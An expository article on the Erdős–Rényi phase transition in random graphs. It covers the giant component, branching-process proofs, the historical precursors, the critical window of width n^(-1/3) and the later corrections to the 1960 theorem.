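# The Giant Component in Random Graphs: The Erdős–Rényi Transition and Its "Double Jump"

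## What did Erdős and Rényi discover?

A random graph is a network whose links are placed by chance. When random links are added one at a time between a large number of points, they at first form only small clusters, each containing a tiny fraction of the points. Once there is about one link for every two points, one cluster, the giant component, starts to outgrow the rest, and it soon holds a fixed share of all the points. The Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős (1913–1996) and Alfréd Rényi (1921–1970) gave the first detailed account of this change in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (1960), which followed such a network from its first link onwards. They suggested that it might serve as a rough model of how railway, road or electricity networks grow, but conceded that a realistic version would have to drop the assumption that all links are equally likely.

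### Graphs, components and trees

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of links, called edges, each of which joins two different vertices. The edges have no direction, and no pair of vertices has more than one. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Every edge adds one to the degree of two vertices, so a graph with n vertices and N edges has an average degree of c = 2N/n. For example, a graph with a million vertices and 500,000 edges has an average degree of one.

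A path is a chain of edges linking one vertex to another. A component is a set of vertices joined to one another by paths and to nothing outside the set, so a vertex without edges is a component on its own. A path that returns to its starting point is a cycle. A component without cycles is a tree, and a tree on k vertices has k − 1 edges, the fewest that can connect them. Adding an edge between two vertices of a tree creates exactly one cycle. Adding a second edge gives the component more edges than vertices, and such a component is called complex.

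### Two ways to make a random graph

Erdős and Rényi began with n vertices and no edges. At each step they added an edge between a pair of vertices not yet linked, chosen uniformly at random. After N steps, every graph with n vertices and N edges is equally likely. They treated N as a kind of time, which is why the title refers to "evolution".

Most later work uses a different model, G(n,p), in which each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of vertices receives an edge with probability p, independently of the others. The average degree is then p(n − 1), so setting p = c/n makes it close to c.

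For present purposes the two models agree. Independent coin flips leave the total number of edges to chance, but given a total of N, all graphs with N edges are equally likely, as in the first model. The total also varies little. With a million vertices and p = 1/n, it averages 500,000 with a standard deviation of about 700, and a change of one standard deviation shifts the average degree by only 0.0014. The models still differ on some properties, such as whether the number of edges is even, and Erdős and Rényi claimed agreement for many problems, not all.

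All 500,000 edges could fall among just 1,001 of the million vertices and leave the other 998,999 isolated, though this is extremely unlikely. The theorems therefore hold "with high probability", meaning with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows (Erdős and Rényi wrote of "almost all" graphs). They describe the limit for larger and larger graphs, and how big n must be before that limit is a good guide can be surprising.

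The theorems also describe sizes by their order. A quantity is of order n^(2/3), for example, if it stays between two positive constant multiples of n^(2/3) as n grows. The three orders that matter here are log n (the natural logarithm), n^(2/3) and n. They are about 14, 10,000 and 1,000,000 for a million vertices, and about 21, 1,000,000 and 1,000,000,000 for a billion. The gaps between them grow without limit as n increases.

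### The theorem of 1960

In their original paper, Erdős and Rényi use c for the number of edges per vertex, N/n, which is half the average degree. Their critical value is therefore 1/2, where modern texts have 1. The statement below uses average degree.

| Regime | Average degree | Edges, if n = 1,000,000 | Order of the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | a fixed value below 1 | fewer than 500,000 | log n |
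| Critical | 1 | 500,000 | n^(2/3) |
| Supercritical | a fixed value above 1 | more than 500,000 | n |

The fixed value can be arbitrarily close to one. In *Random Graphs*, Kang and Petrášek (2014) give the example that moving from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the largest component from logarithmic order to a fixed share of all vertices, if n is large enough.

Below the threshold, nearly all vertices belong to trees, and the few left over are in components with exactly one cycle. The largest component is a tree of about (1/α)(log n − (5/2) log log n) vertices, where α = c − 1 − log c. As c approaches one, α shrinks to zero, so 1/α grows without limit. Erdős and Rényi remarked that one could have guessed from this alone that a larger component must appear at the threshold.

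Erdős and Rényi proved that a tree of order n^(2/3) appears in a random graph on n vertices when the ratio of the number of edges to n/2 tends to one. Later authors had to tighten this condition considerably.

Above the threshold the largest component holds a share y of all the vertices, and y is the positive solution of

1 − y = e^(−cy).

The 1960 paper has this in another form. Its authors found the number x between 0 and 1 for which x e^(−x) = c e^(−c), and gave the giant share as 1 − x/c. If one writes x as c(1 − y) and cancels the common factors, the equation above drops out. (Why a formula of this kind should govern the size of a cluster is a matter for the proof.)

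There is only one such component. All the others are again of order log n at most, and nearly all are trees. In *The Giant Component*, a survey written for the fiftieth anniversary of the result, Spencer compares this to a solar system with a Jupiter and a Ceres but no Saturn.

The largest component has order log n when the average degree is just below one, n^(2/3) when it is one, and n when it is just above one. Erdős and Rényi called this a double "jump" and described it as "one of the most striking facts concerning random graphs". Spencer observes that such enthusiasm was unusual in their formal writing. They went further in a five-page summary, also titled *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, calling the sudden change of structure the most surprising fact of the whole investigation.

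### A run on a million vertices

Spencer reports a typical computer run on a million vertices. With 400,000 edges (an average degree of 0.8), the largest component had 168 vertices. With 600,000 edges (an average degree of 1.2), it had 309,433, more than 1,800 times as many.

In the supercritical case, c = 1.2, the equation gives y = 0.3137, or about 313,700 vertices. The figure from the run was 1.4 per cent lower.

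The subcritical figure is a rougher fit. With c = 0.8, α is only 0.023, and the formula for the largest tree gives roughly 310 vertices, nearly twice what the computer found. The run was not a fluke. Erdős and Rényi also had a formula for the average number of separate trees with k vertices,

n k^(k−2) c^(k−1) e^(−ck) / k!,

and if one adds this up for every k from 168 upwards, the total is about 0.8. A largest tree of around 168 vertices is thus just what one should expect. The trouble lies with the tidier formula, which becomes accurate only when log n is large, and at a million vertices log n is still 14. It also shows how much a constant can hide: a component "of order log n" may have well over a hundred vertices where log n is 14.

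The largest component grew enormously between the two snapshots, but because they are 200,000 edges apart, they cannot show whether the growth was sudden or gradual.

The giant component keeps growing after 600,000 edges. As more edges are added, the small trees join it, the larger ones sooner on average because they have more vertices where a new edge can attach. Erdős and Rényi showed that a tree of k vertices lasts on average for another n/(2k) edges, whatever its age. In a graph of a million vertices, an isolated vertex stays isolated for another 500,000 edges on average, and a tree of ten vertices lasts for another 50,000. The last pieces to join are single vertices, and they do so only when the graph has about ½ n log n edges, or about 6.9 million here. The giant component therefore emerges long before the whole graph becomes connected, although mathematicians studied connection first.

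### Who had found what before

In *On random graphs I* (1959), Erdős and Rényi studied when a random graph is connected. If the graph has n vertices and ½ n log n + a·n edges, where a is any fixed number, the probability that it is connected tends to e^(−e^(−2a)) as n grows. At a = 0 this is about 37 per cent. Erdős and the American mathematician Hassler Whitney had obtained a less exact version some twenty years earlier but never published it. Erdős and Rényi end the 1959 paper with the more general question of how the size of the largest component depends on the number of edges, which they defer to their 1960 paper.

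In the same year, Gilbert (1959), in *Random Graphs*, studied the model G(n,p), in which each pair of vertices is joined independently with probability p. The model is Gilbert's, although it is often named after Erdős and Rényi. He also asked whether the whole graph is connected. Erdős and Rényi acknowledged his work in their summary and added that their exact threshold for connection does not follow from his inequalities.

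The transition was studied earlier in polymer chemistry, where small molecules with several reactive sites bond into branched chains and, at a certain stage, the liquid sets into a gel. The theory of this goes back to Flory (1941), in *Molecular Size Distribution in Three Dimensional Polymers. I. Gelation*. According to Stockmayer, a chemist who extended the theory soon afterwards, Flory had shown that very large molecules appear suddenly at a critical extent of reaction, and that this predicted point is very near the one at which chemists see the gel form. For molecules with f identical sites, the critical fraction of reacted sites is 1/(f − 1), or one half when f is three. At that fraction, a molecule reached through one bond has on average one further bond to another molecule. The same balance occurs in a random graph when the average degree is one. The gel also grows much as the giant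 component does. Stauffer (1981), in *Can Percolation Theory Be Applied to Critical Phenomena at Gel Points?*, notes that in this classical theory the gel's share of the material starts from zero and rises in proportion to the distance past the gel point, though he doubted that real gels follow this rule so close to that point.

Closer still to the later theorem are Solomonoff and Rapoport (1951), in *Connectivity of Random Nets*. They imagined a large number of neurons, each of which sends out a fibres, or axons, to neurons chosen at random, and they asked what share of the net one can reach from an arbitrary starting neuron. They called the expected share γ and derived

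γ = 1 − e^(−aγ).

Replacing γ with y and a with c gives the equation for the giant component's share of the vertices, nine years before Erdős and Rényi. Solomonoff and Rapoport also deduced from it that γ is zero when a is at most 1, then rises with an initial slope of 2 and reaches about 0.8 at a = 2. They pointed out that the same curve gives the expected share of a population that an epidemic eventually infects, where a is the number of people each carrier infects.

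The links in their net have a direction, unlike those in an Erdős–Rényi graph. Their argument was also not a proof, because at each step they replaced the random number of newly reached neurons with its expected value. They acknowledged that a rigorous treatment would have to follow the whole distribution. They checked the approximation at a = 1, where Rapoport already had a result by another method. His result gives γ as about 1.25/√n, while the approximation gives about 1.41/√n. They judged the agreement tolerable and left open how good the approximation is when a is above one.

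Historians divide the credit differently. Karoński and Ruciński (2013), in *The Origins of the Theory of Random Graphs*, firmly trace the theory's beginning to the eight papers that Erdős and Rényi published together between 1959 and 1968. Holme (2019), in *Firsts in network science*, credits Solomonoff and Rapoport with deriving the transition first, but grants that Erdős and Rényi went deeper. Holme has the stronger case on who first found the threshold and the curve above it for a random network, since Solomonoff and Rapoport published both in 1951. But they studied only how many neurons a single neuron could reach on average. In 1960, Erdős and Rényi supplied the proof, the sizes of the clusters on either side of the threshold, and the n^(2/3) size at the threshold itself, without which there would be no double jump.

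## Why does the giant component appear at an average degree of one?

The component of a random vertex can be found by following edges outward from it. This search soon ends if each vertex leads on average to less than one new vertex, but if the average is more than one, the search may continue until it has covered a fixed fraction of the graph. In a random graph this average is very nearly c, the average degree, so the threshold is c = 1.

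In 1960, Erdős and Rényi counted trees instead of using the outward search. According to *The phase transition in inhomogeneous random graphs*, Karp was perhaps the first to apply this search to random graphs, in work on directed graphs, and Kendall had earlier used similar ideas for epidemics.

### Following the edges outward

The search keeps a queue that at first holds only the starting vertex. At each step it takes a vertex from the queue, checks it for edges to every vertex not yet found, adds any new neighbours to the queue and crosses the vertex off. When the queue is empty, the crossed-off vertices are exactly the starting vertex's component. The search never checks the same pair of vertices twice, so in G(n,p) each check finds an edge with probability c/n, independently of the earlier checks.

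The starting vertex has n − 1 such flips, and the number of successes has a binomial distribution with a mean of about c. When n is large, this is almost the same as a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k neighbours is e^(−c) c^k / k!. At c = 1.2, a vertex has no neighbours with probability 0.30, one with 0.36, two with 0.22, and three or more with 0.12.

The next vertex in the queue also has about c new neighbours on average. The flip that found it is independent of its other flips, so it still has c further edges on average, and c + 1 in all. This is higher than the average degree because vertices with more edges can be reached in more ways. Spencer's general rule uses d*, the average degree of a randomly chosen end of a randomly chosen edge. The search can keep going if d* is above 2. In G(n,p), d* is c + 1, so the threshold is c = 1. If instead every vertex had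 exactly one edge, the average degree would still be one, but d* would also be 1, and the graph would consist only of separate pairs.

### When a family dies out

Suppose for now that the supply of new vertices never runs low. The search then builds a branching process, a family tree in which each individual independently has a Poisson number of children with mean c.

Generation t has c^t members on average. With c = 0.8, the tenth generation averages 0.11 members, so the probability that it has any is at most 0.11. The bound c^t shrinks to zero as t grows, so the family is certain to die out. Its average total size is 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c), which is 5 when c = 0.8.

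At c = 1 every generation has one member on average, and averages no longer settle the matter. Let z_t be the probability that the family has died out by generation t. For it to be gone by generation t + 1, the line of each of the first individual's children must be gone within t generations. With k children this has probability z_t^k, and averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

z_(t+1) = e^(−c(1 − z_t)), starting from z_0 = 0.

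For c = 1, the probabilities that a family has died out by each of the first five generations are 0.37, 0.53, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73, and they continue to rise slowly towards 1. Only 27 per cent of families survive to the fifth generation, but they have an average of 3.7 members in that generation, which keeps the overall average at one. *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes* (2011) states the general theorem that a process with a mean of exactly one dies out with certainty, unless every individual always has exactly one child. The total size of the family is then finite with certainty, yet its average is infinite. Spencer recalls finding such variables funny and anomalous as an undergraduate, and later learning that they appear all the time at critical points.

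Now let c be above 1. The probabilities z_t rise towards a limit z, the probability that the family ever dies out, and z must satisfy z = e^(−c(1 − z)). Writing y = 1 − z for the probability that it survives for ever gives

1 − y = e^(−cy),

the equation from the 1960 theorem. It always has the solution y = 0. To see when there is another, Šubelj looks at the slope of the curve 1 − e^(−cy) at y = 0, which is c. The curve flattens as y grows. If c is at most 1, it therefore stays below the straight line of slope one and never meets it again. If c is above 1, it starts out above the line and must cross it later, at a positive y.

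The positive solution is the right one because the z_t start at zero and increase, and a step of the recursion cannot take them past a solution. They therefore converge to the smaller of the two values of z, which for c = 1.2 is 0.686 rather than 1.

Francis Galton and Henry Watson missed this. In 1873 Galton asked in the *Educational Times* what proportion of surnames would die out if each man had a random number of sons, and Watson took up the problem. Watson and Galton (1874), in *Extinction of Families*, found the right equation for the extinction probability, noticed that 1 solves it, and concluded that all surnames eventually die out. They found this unsurprising, since a lost surname never comes back and every generation brings another chance of loss. But these chances can add up to less than one, because a surname that has lasted a long time usually has many bearers and is very unlikely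 to lose them all.

Their own table was evidence against this. It covered a case in which men have 1.25 sons on average and a 23.7 per cent chance of having none. The share of extinct surnames rose from 0.237 after one generation to 0.533 after ten, by which time each generation added only 0.006. The share was levelling off just below the smaller solution of their equation, which is about 0.553. Galton later reprinted the passage in *Natural Inheritance*.

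Jagers (2009), in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, reports that the French statistician Bienaymé had already stated the correct answer in 1845, and that a proof appeared in a book by Cournot two years later. Even so, more than fifty years passed before anyone corrected Watson and Galton. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane got the answer essentially right, and Steffensen gave a fully correct version in 1930.

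### From one search to the whole graph

A family tree can grow forever, but a component has at most n vertices. Bollobás and Riordan (2012), in *A simple branching process approach to the phase transition in G_{n,p}*, handle this difference by bounding the search above and below with two branching processes. For the upper bound, they add fictitious vertices so that each individual always has n candidates for children, and the real component is therefore at most as large. For the lower bound, they choose a number k and give each individual only n − k candidates until the search has found k vertices. Up to that point, the real search always has at least that many candidates.

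With a million vertices, c = 1.2 and k = 10,000, the lower process has a mean of 1.188 and survives with probability 0.299, while the upper one survives with probability 0.314. The probability that a random vertex lies in a component of at least 10,000 vertices is therefore between these two figures, up to a negligible error. As n grows, k can be a shrinking fraction of n, so both bounds converge to y.

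A search that gets this far eventually stops because fewer and fewer vertices are left to find. Once it has found a fraction δ of all the vertices, the average number of new neighbours has dropped from c to c(1 − δ). Spencer calls this "ecological limitation". At c = 1.2, the average reaches one when the search has found a sixth of the vertices. The search continues past that point because a long queue has built up, but the queue shrinks from then on.

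One can work out where it ends. Suppose the search has crossed off a fraction τ of the vertices. Any given vertex has then had τn coin flips that could have found it, and all of them missed with probability (1 − c/n)^(τn), or about e^(−cτ). This is therefore the share of vertices not yet found. The vertices in the queue make up the rest:

queue / n ≈ 1 − τ − e^(−cτ).

In a graph of a million vertices with c = 1.2, the queue is longest after the search has processed about 152,000 vertices. It then holds about 14,700 vertices, and about 833,000 are still to be found. The queue is empty when 1 − τ = e^(−cτ), which is the same equation as the one for y, so the search ends after about 313,700 vertices.

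Spencer (2007), in *The Erdős-Rényi Phase Transition*, uses this kind of count to show that a search cannot stop halfway. The queue's length varies by chance, but only by an amount of order √n. When the queue in the example is longest, at 14,700 vertices, the standard deviation of its length is under 400, so it has no realistic chance of being empty. A search either ends early, while the queue is still short, or continues until it has reached roughly yn vertices.

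Mehrabian (2010), in notes also titled *The Giant Component*, proves a version of this for any fixed c above 1: with high probability, no component has a size between 34c/(c − 1)² × log n and n^(2/3). The constants are large enough to limit the result's use on real graphs. At c = 1.2 and a million vertices, the lower limit is about 14,100 and the upper limit is 10,000, so the result rules out nothing until n reaches about 1.8 million. *Critical Percolation on Random Networks with Prescribed Degrees* (2018) describes the same division into small components and a giant for a wide range of random graphs other than G(n,p), provided the number of edges is proportional to the number of vertices.

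So far y is a probability for one starting vertex. To turn it into a share of all vertices, Mehrabian compares searches from two different vertices. A search that ends early uses up so few vertices that it hardly affects the second search, so the two outcomes are almost independent. The number of vertices in small components therefore stays close to its average, (1 − y)n, much as the number of heads in a long run of coin flips stays close to half the number of flips.

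The equation also has a direct interpretation. A vertex lies outside the giant component only if it has no edge to any of the yn vertices inside it. This has probability (1 − c/n)^(yn), or about e^(−cy), which must equal the share of vertices outside, 1 − y.

| Average degree c | Edges, if n = 1,000,000 | Giant share y | Share of vertices without any edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 0.176 | 0.333 |
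| 1.2 | 600,000 | 0.314 | 0.301 |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 0.583 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.797 | 0.135 |

The 309,433 vertices in the million-vertex run are slightly below the share of vertices expected for c = 1.2. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that the difference, as a share of n, tends to zero.

The giant component grows fastest at the start. In a graph with a million vertices, the first 50,000 edges past the threshold add about 176,000 vertices to it, or 3.5 per edge. Between average degrees of 1.5 and 2, another 250,000 edges add only 214,000 vertices, less than one per edge. Growth slows because the components left to absorb are small. At an average degree of 2, two thirds of the vertices outside the giant component have no edges.

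### Why there is only one

The search shows that about yn vertices lie in large components, but not yet that they all lie in the same one. Two separate random graphs of n/2 vertices each, both with average degree c, can be treated as a single graph on n vertices. A search from any vertex proceeds as before and survives with probability y, but the largest component holds only a fraction y/2 of the vertices.

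Van der Hofstad (2021), in *The giant in random graphs is almost local*, extends this point to random graphs in general. If the surroundings of a typical vertex look more and more like some random tree as n grows, the probability that the tree is infinite is an upper limit on the share of vertices in the giant component. The two are equal if and only if the probability that two random vertices lie in different components, each with at least k vertices, vanishes as n, and then k, tends to infinity. The pair of half-sized graphs does not meet this condition, because two vertices in large components are in different halves half the time.

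In G(n,p), the queue calculation shows that every large component has about yn vertices. The average total number of vertices in large components is also yn, but Spencer points out that this would be true even if the graph had two such components half the time and none the other half.

Two giants would be unstable. At c = 1.2, with 31 per cent of the vertices in each, a single extra edge would join them with a probability of about 0.2. But as Spencer says, high instability is not the same as nonexistence. One can prove nonexistence from this instability by "sprinkling" a few extra edges over the graph.

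Suppose that a random graph of a million vertices with c = 1.2 had two components of about 313,700 vertices each, and that every pair of vertices then got a further chance of n^(−4/3), or one in 100 million, of receiving an edge. This sprinkling adds about 5,000 edges and raises the average degree from 1.2 to 1.21. Some 98 billion pairs have one vertex in each component, so about 980 of the new edges would join the two, and the probability that none did is around e^(−980). The components would merge into one of at least 627,000 vertices. But the new graph is also a random graph, and at an average degree of 1.21 the largest component has only about 326,000 vertices. So a random graph with c = 1.2 almost never has two giant components.

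The same argument works for any fixed c above 1. Sprinkling adds n^(−1/3) to the average degree, an amount that tends to zero, while the expected number of edges between the two components is y²n^(2/3), which grows without limit.

Bollobás and Riordan build the graph in two rounds, with nearly all the edges in the first. The large components then hold almost yn vertices in total, however these are distributed among them, and the second round joins nearly all of these vertices into one component. They credit the method to Erdős and Rényi, whose original version starts from components that need only be larger than some constant A. Erdős and Rényi then added further edges, numbering a small fixed fraction of n. If no single component dominated after this, one could split the vertices of the old components into two sizeable groups with no edge between them. Each old component would lie wholly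 in one group, so if the components have H vertices in total, there are at most 2^(H/A) such splits. For any given split, the probability that no new edge joins the two groups is exponentially small in n. If A is large enough, this outweighs the number of splits, so with high probability new edges join the two groups in every such split.

### How large the other components get

The search from a vertex in the giant component never checks for edges between two vertices outside that component. What remains after removing the giant is therefore a random graph, with about (1 − y)n vertices and an average degree of c(1 − y). At c = 1.2, this leaves 686,300 vertices with an average degree of 0.82. The remainder is subcritical for every c above 1, because the queue is shrinking at the end of the search, so each vertex must by then be finding fewer than one new vertex on average. The sizes of the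 other components can therefore be found by studying graphs below the threshold.

When c is below 1, the branching process gives a quick bound on component size. The probability that a family has more than u members falls exponentially with u. Mehrabian shows that for u slightly above 2 log n/(1 − c)², this probability summed over all n starting vertices tends to zero. With high probability, then, no component is larger than that, so the largest is at most of order log n. The bound is loose. At c = 0.8 and a million vertices, it allows components of about 690 vertices, while the largest in the run had 168.

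Counting trees does better. To form a tree component on k vertices, where k is small compared with √n,

- one can choose the k vertices in about n^k / k! ways;
- one can connect them into a tree in k^(k−2) ways, by a formula of Cayley's;
- the k − 1 edges of the tree must all be present, with probability (c/n)^(k−1);
- there must be no edge from these vertices to any of the others, which has a probability of about e^(−ck).

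The product is Erdős and Rényi's formula for the average number of trees with k vertices,

n k^(k−2) c^(k−1) e^(−ck) / k!.

The branching process leads to the same expression. The probability that a family has exactly k members is e^(−ck)(ck)^(k−1)/k!. Multiplying by n gives the expected number of vertices in components of size k, and dividing that by k gives the expected number of such components.

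Stirling's approximation, k! ≈ √(2πk) (k/e)^k, makes the formula easier to read. The expected number becomes about

n k^(−5/2) e^(−αk) / (c√(2π)), where α is again c − 1 − log c.

The power k^(−5/2) gradually reduces the number of larger trees, and the exponential factor eventually cuts them off. With c = 0.8, α is 0.0231, so the exponential factor alone makes trees about ten times rarer for each additional 100 vertices.

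Summing over all sizes from k upwards gives the expected number of trees with at least k vertices. For a million vertices and c = 0.8, this number is 11.5 for trees of 100 vertices or more, 0.79 for 168 or more, and 0.0075 for 310 or more. Erdős and Rényi proved that the number of very large trees approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of at least one tree with 168 or more vertices is therefore about 1 − e^(−0.79), or 55 per cent. The median size of the largest tree is about 171 vertices, and in four runs out of five the size should be between roughly 140 and 225.

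The simpler formula for the size of the largest tree gives too large a value because it omits all terms that stay bounded as n grows. These terms amount to about 140 vertices when n is one million.

The count of trees also holds above the threshold, where α is positive again. At c = 1.2, α is 0.0177, and the same sum gives a size of about 195 vertices for the largest tree outside the giant component, compared with about 313,700 for the giant component itself. As c approaches one from either side, α approaches zero and the exponential factor no longer keeps the trees small.

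## How wide is the transition, and why?

When the average degree is exactly one, only a power of k remains in the formulas for trees and families. In a branching process with a mean of one child, a family has exactly k members with probability about k^(−3/2)/√(2π), and at least k members with probability about 0.8/√k, so about one family in 125 reaches 10,000 members. With a mean of 0.8 children, the probability of reaching that size is below 10^(−100).

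### The largest component at an average degree of one

Spencer uses a short heuristic to get from this tail to the size of the largest component. If every search behaved like a branching process, an average of about 0.8n/√k vertices would lie in components of at least k vertices. Any such component contains at least k vertices itself, so one is plausible only if 0.8n/√k is at least about k, which means k is at most about 0.86n^(2/3).

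With a million vertices, this limit is about 8,600. On average, 2,500 vertices would lie in components of 100,000 or more. Any such component has at least 100,000 vertices, so the probability that one exists is at most 2.5 per cent. About 80,000 vertices would lie in components of 100 or more, enough for a few hundred such components.

The heuristic leaves out the shortage of new vertices, which starts to matter at the same component size. By the time a search has crossed off k vertices, the average number of new neighbours has fallen from 1 to about 1 − k/n. Over the whole search the shortage adds up to about k²/(2n), while chance moves the length of the queue by about √k. The two are equal when k^(3/2) = 2n, which again makes k of order n^(2/3). In much smaller components the shortage has little effect compared with chance, and it almost always ends the search before a much larger component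 can form.

Nachmias and Peres (2008), in *The critical random graph, with martingales*, prove the upper limit using little more than the theory of fair games. Suppose first that new vertices never run low. At c = 1 the queue then gains as much as it loses on average, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Its length starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, so it reaches H before the queue empties with probability at most 1/H. The square of the length grows by about one per step on average, so the length reaches either 0 or H within H + 3 steps on average. It therefore stays between 0 and H for H² steps with probability at most 2/H. A search that lasts longer than H² steps must either reach H or stay between 0 and H for that long, so its probability is at most 3/H. Setting k = H², a vertex lies in a component of more than k vertices with probability at most 3/√k, which has the right power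 of k but a worse constant than 0.8.

Spencer's counting step then bounds the probability that the largest component exceeds A n^(2/3) by 6/A^(3/2). For A = 10 this is 19 per cent. When Nachmias and Peres also take the shortage of new vertices into account, the bound becomes

(4/A) e^(−A²(A − 4)/32),

which for A = 10 is about three in a billion. It holds for every n above 1,000 and every A above 8, so a random graph of a million vertices with an average degree of one practically never has a component of more than 100,000.

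Their lower bound on the size of the largest component is much weaker. The largest component has fewer than δn^(2/3) vertices with probability at most 15δ^(3/5), for δ below 0.1 and n large enough. For a million vertices and δ = 0.001, this means only that the largest component has fewer than ten vertices at most 24 per cent of the time, which is obvious without the bound. The bound still establishes the order n^(2/3), because it tends to zero with δ whatever the size of the graph.

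### When one component stands out

Now let the average degree be 1 + ε for some small positive ε. Taking logarithms in 1 − y = e^(−cy) gives

y + y²/2 + y³/3 + … = (1 + ε)y,

and if one drops the cubic and higher terms, y is about 2ε. A family thus survives for ever with a probability of about twice the excess over one. At c = 1.01 the exact figure is 0.0197.

Families that die out also have a typical upper size. For small ε, α is about ε²/2, so the factor e^(−αk) makes little difference until k is around ε^(−2). Spencer notes that families follow the same law as at c = 1 up to that size, and beyond it finite families become exponentially rare. This is because, after k steps, the excess has added about εk to the queue's length and random variation has changed it by about √k. These amounts are equal at k = ε^(−2), and a queue that has lasted much longer than this is usually too long to empty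 again. At c = 1.01, this change happens at around 10,000 members.

About 2εn vertices have families that would survive, and these vertices merge into one component. The others lie in components of order ε^(−2), with an extra logarithmic factor for the very largest. One component is therefore much larger than the rest only if 2εn is far larger than ε^(−2), which means that ε³n must be large, or equivalently that ε must be far larger than n^(−1/3).

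When ε equals n^(−1/3), the two sizes are 2n^(2/3) and n^(2/3), so the surviving families can no longer be distinguished from the rest. The largest component at c = 1 is also of order n^(2/3). Below the threshold, at c = 1 − ε, the exponential factor again becomes significant at sizes around ε^(−2). It therefore suppresses components of order n^(2/3) only when ε^(−2) is well below n^(2/3), which means that ε is well above n^(−1/3). The critical window therefore consists of average degrees 1 + λn^(−1/3), with λ any fixed number. Within it, the largest components are of order n^(2/3), but their exact sizes remain random however large the graph is.

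An average degree of 1 + λn^(−1/3) corresponds to n/2 + λn^(2/3)/2 edges.

| Vertices n | n^(−1/3), the change in average degree per unit of λ | Edges | n^(2/3) | n^(2/3) as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 500 + 50λ | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 + 5,000λ | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 500,000,000 + 500,000λ | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

When n grows a thousandfold, the window becomes ten times narrower measured in average degree, but a hundred times wider measured in edges. With a billion vertices, increasing λ by 1 means adding half a million edges.

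The window has no sharp borders, since λ can be any fixed number. Spencer's computer experiments vary λ from −4 to 4, which is a reasonable working range. In a graph with a thousand vertices, this corresponds to average degrees from 0.6 to 1.4, or 300 to 700 edges, so the transition is too gradual to look much like a threshold. With a million vertices, the average degree ranges from 0.96 to 1.04, and with a billion, from 0.996 to 1.004.

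Kang and Petrášek illustrate the transition with a step from 0.99 to 1.01. In a graph of a million vertices, this step goes from λ = −1 to λ = 1. Both ends are inside the window, so the largest component does not yet go from tiny to giant. With a billion vertices, the same step goes from λ = −10 to λ = 10 and crosses the whole window.

### The error in the 1960 paper

Erdős and Rényi did not know of the window. They stated that the largest component has order n^(2/3) whenever the ratio of the number of edges to n/2 tends to one. This condition is too loose. A graph with n/2 + n^(0.9) edges satisfies it, because n^(0.9) is a vanishing fraction of n/2. But n^(0.9) exceeds n^(2/3) by a factor that grows without limit, and the size of the largest component does too.

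The condition allows largest components of very different sizes. In a graph with a billion vertices, the largest component has about 49,000 vertices if there are one per cent fewer than n/2 edges, and 19.7 million if there are one per cent more. The supposed order, n^(2/3), is one million.

The statement is correct for exactly n/2 edges, but Nachmias and Peres point out that the 1960 argument proved only half of it. Counting trees shows that a tree of that order exists, but it cannot rule out a larger component with cycles.

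Bollobás (1984) corrected the statement 24 years later, noting in a parenthesis in the introduction to *The Evolution of Random Graphs* that it "is not true". His replacement relies on a gap in the component sizes. He proved that, with high probability, from about n/2 + √(log n) n^(2/3) edges onwards, no component has between ½n^(2/3) and n^(2/3) vertices.

This gap limits the number of large components. Two components below the gap together have fewer than n^(2/3) vertices, so if an edge joins them, the merged component is too small to lie above the gap. No component can lie inside the gap, so the merged component must still be below it. Small components can therefore become part of a large component only by joining one that already exists, and the number of large components can fall but not rise.

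Bollobás still had to show that the existing large components merge. He divided their vertices into groups of at least n^(2/3), each within a single component, and then added more random edges, a method called sprinkling. Adding about n^(2/3)/2 edges joins any two given groups with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. The groups can therefore be treated as points in a random graph where each pair has a better than even chance of an edge. The number of groups grows with n, and such a graph is almost certainly connected when it has many points, so all the large components merge into one.

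The factor √(log n) grows very slowly, but it still matters at realistic sizes. For a million vertices it is 3.7, so the theorem applies only from λ = 7.4, about 37,000 edges past the threshold. Tomasz Łuczak removed the logarithmic errors in 1990, as Nachmias and Peres (2007) recount in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*. The results now hold whenever λ tends to infinity, however slowly. Bollobás and Łuczak both relied on intricate counts of the connected graphs with a given number of vertices and edges. Nachmias and Peres again follow the queue instead, and their method also works for random graphs in which all vertices have the same degree, where such counts are not available.

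### Just below and just above the window

The corrected picture has five phases instead of three, because it adds a barely subcritical phase below the window and a barely supercritical phase above it. In both, the average degree tends to one as n grows, but slowly enough for ε³n to tend to infinity.

| | Barely subcritical, c = 1 − ε | Barely supercritical, c = 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|
| Largest component | about 2ε^(−2) log(ε³n) | about 2εn |
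| Second largest | about 2ε^(−2) log(ε³n) | about 2ε^(−2) log(ε³n) |
| Structure | trees and components with one cycle | the largest is complex; the others are trees or have one cycle |
| Largest, if n is a billion and ε = 0.01 | 49,000 | 19.7 million |

Below the window, the largest component, the second largest and so on down to any fixed rank all have the same size to a first approximation. Above it, one component has far more than n^(2/3) vertices and every other has far fewer. Spencer calls this the dominant component. It is not yet a giant component, because its share of the vertices, 2ε, still tends to zero.

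The logarithm in these formulas comes from the count of trees. Around size ε^(−2), where the exponential factor becomes significant, the number of trees is of order ε³n. Each additional 2ε^(−2) vertices makes trees rarer by a factor of e or more, so few or none remain after about log(ε³n) such steps. In the example with a billion vertices, ε³n is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9, so the formula gives a largest component of 138,000 vertices. Adding up the expected numbers of trees instead gives a median of about 49,000, the figure in the table. The formula omits terms that matter even in very large graphs, as does the formula for the largest tree further below the threshold.

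The small components are almost the same on both sides of the threshold. Removing the dominant component from a graph with c = 1 + ε leaves an average degree of about (1 + ε)(1 − 2ε), or roughly 1 − ε, so the rest of the graph is barely subcritical. For a million vertices, the same count of trees gives about 1,150 vertices for both the largest component at c = 0.95 and the second largest at c = 1.05. Bollobás compared the number of trees of each size on the two sides and found fewer above the threshold by a fraction of about 2ε, which is also the fraction of vertices in the dominant component.

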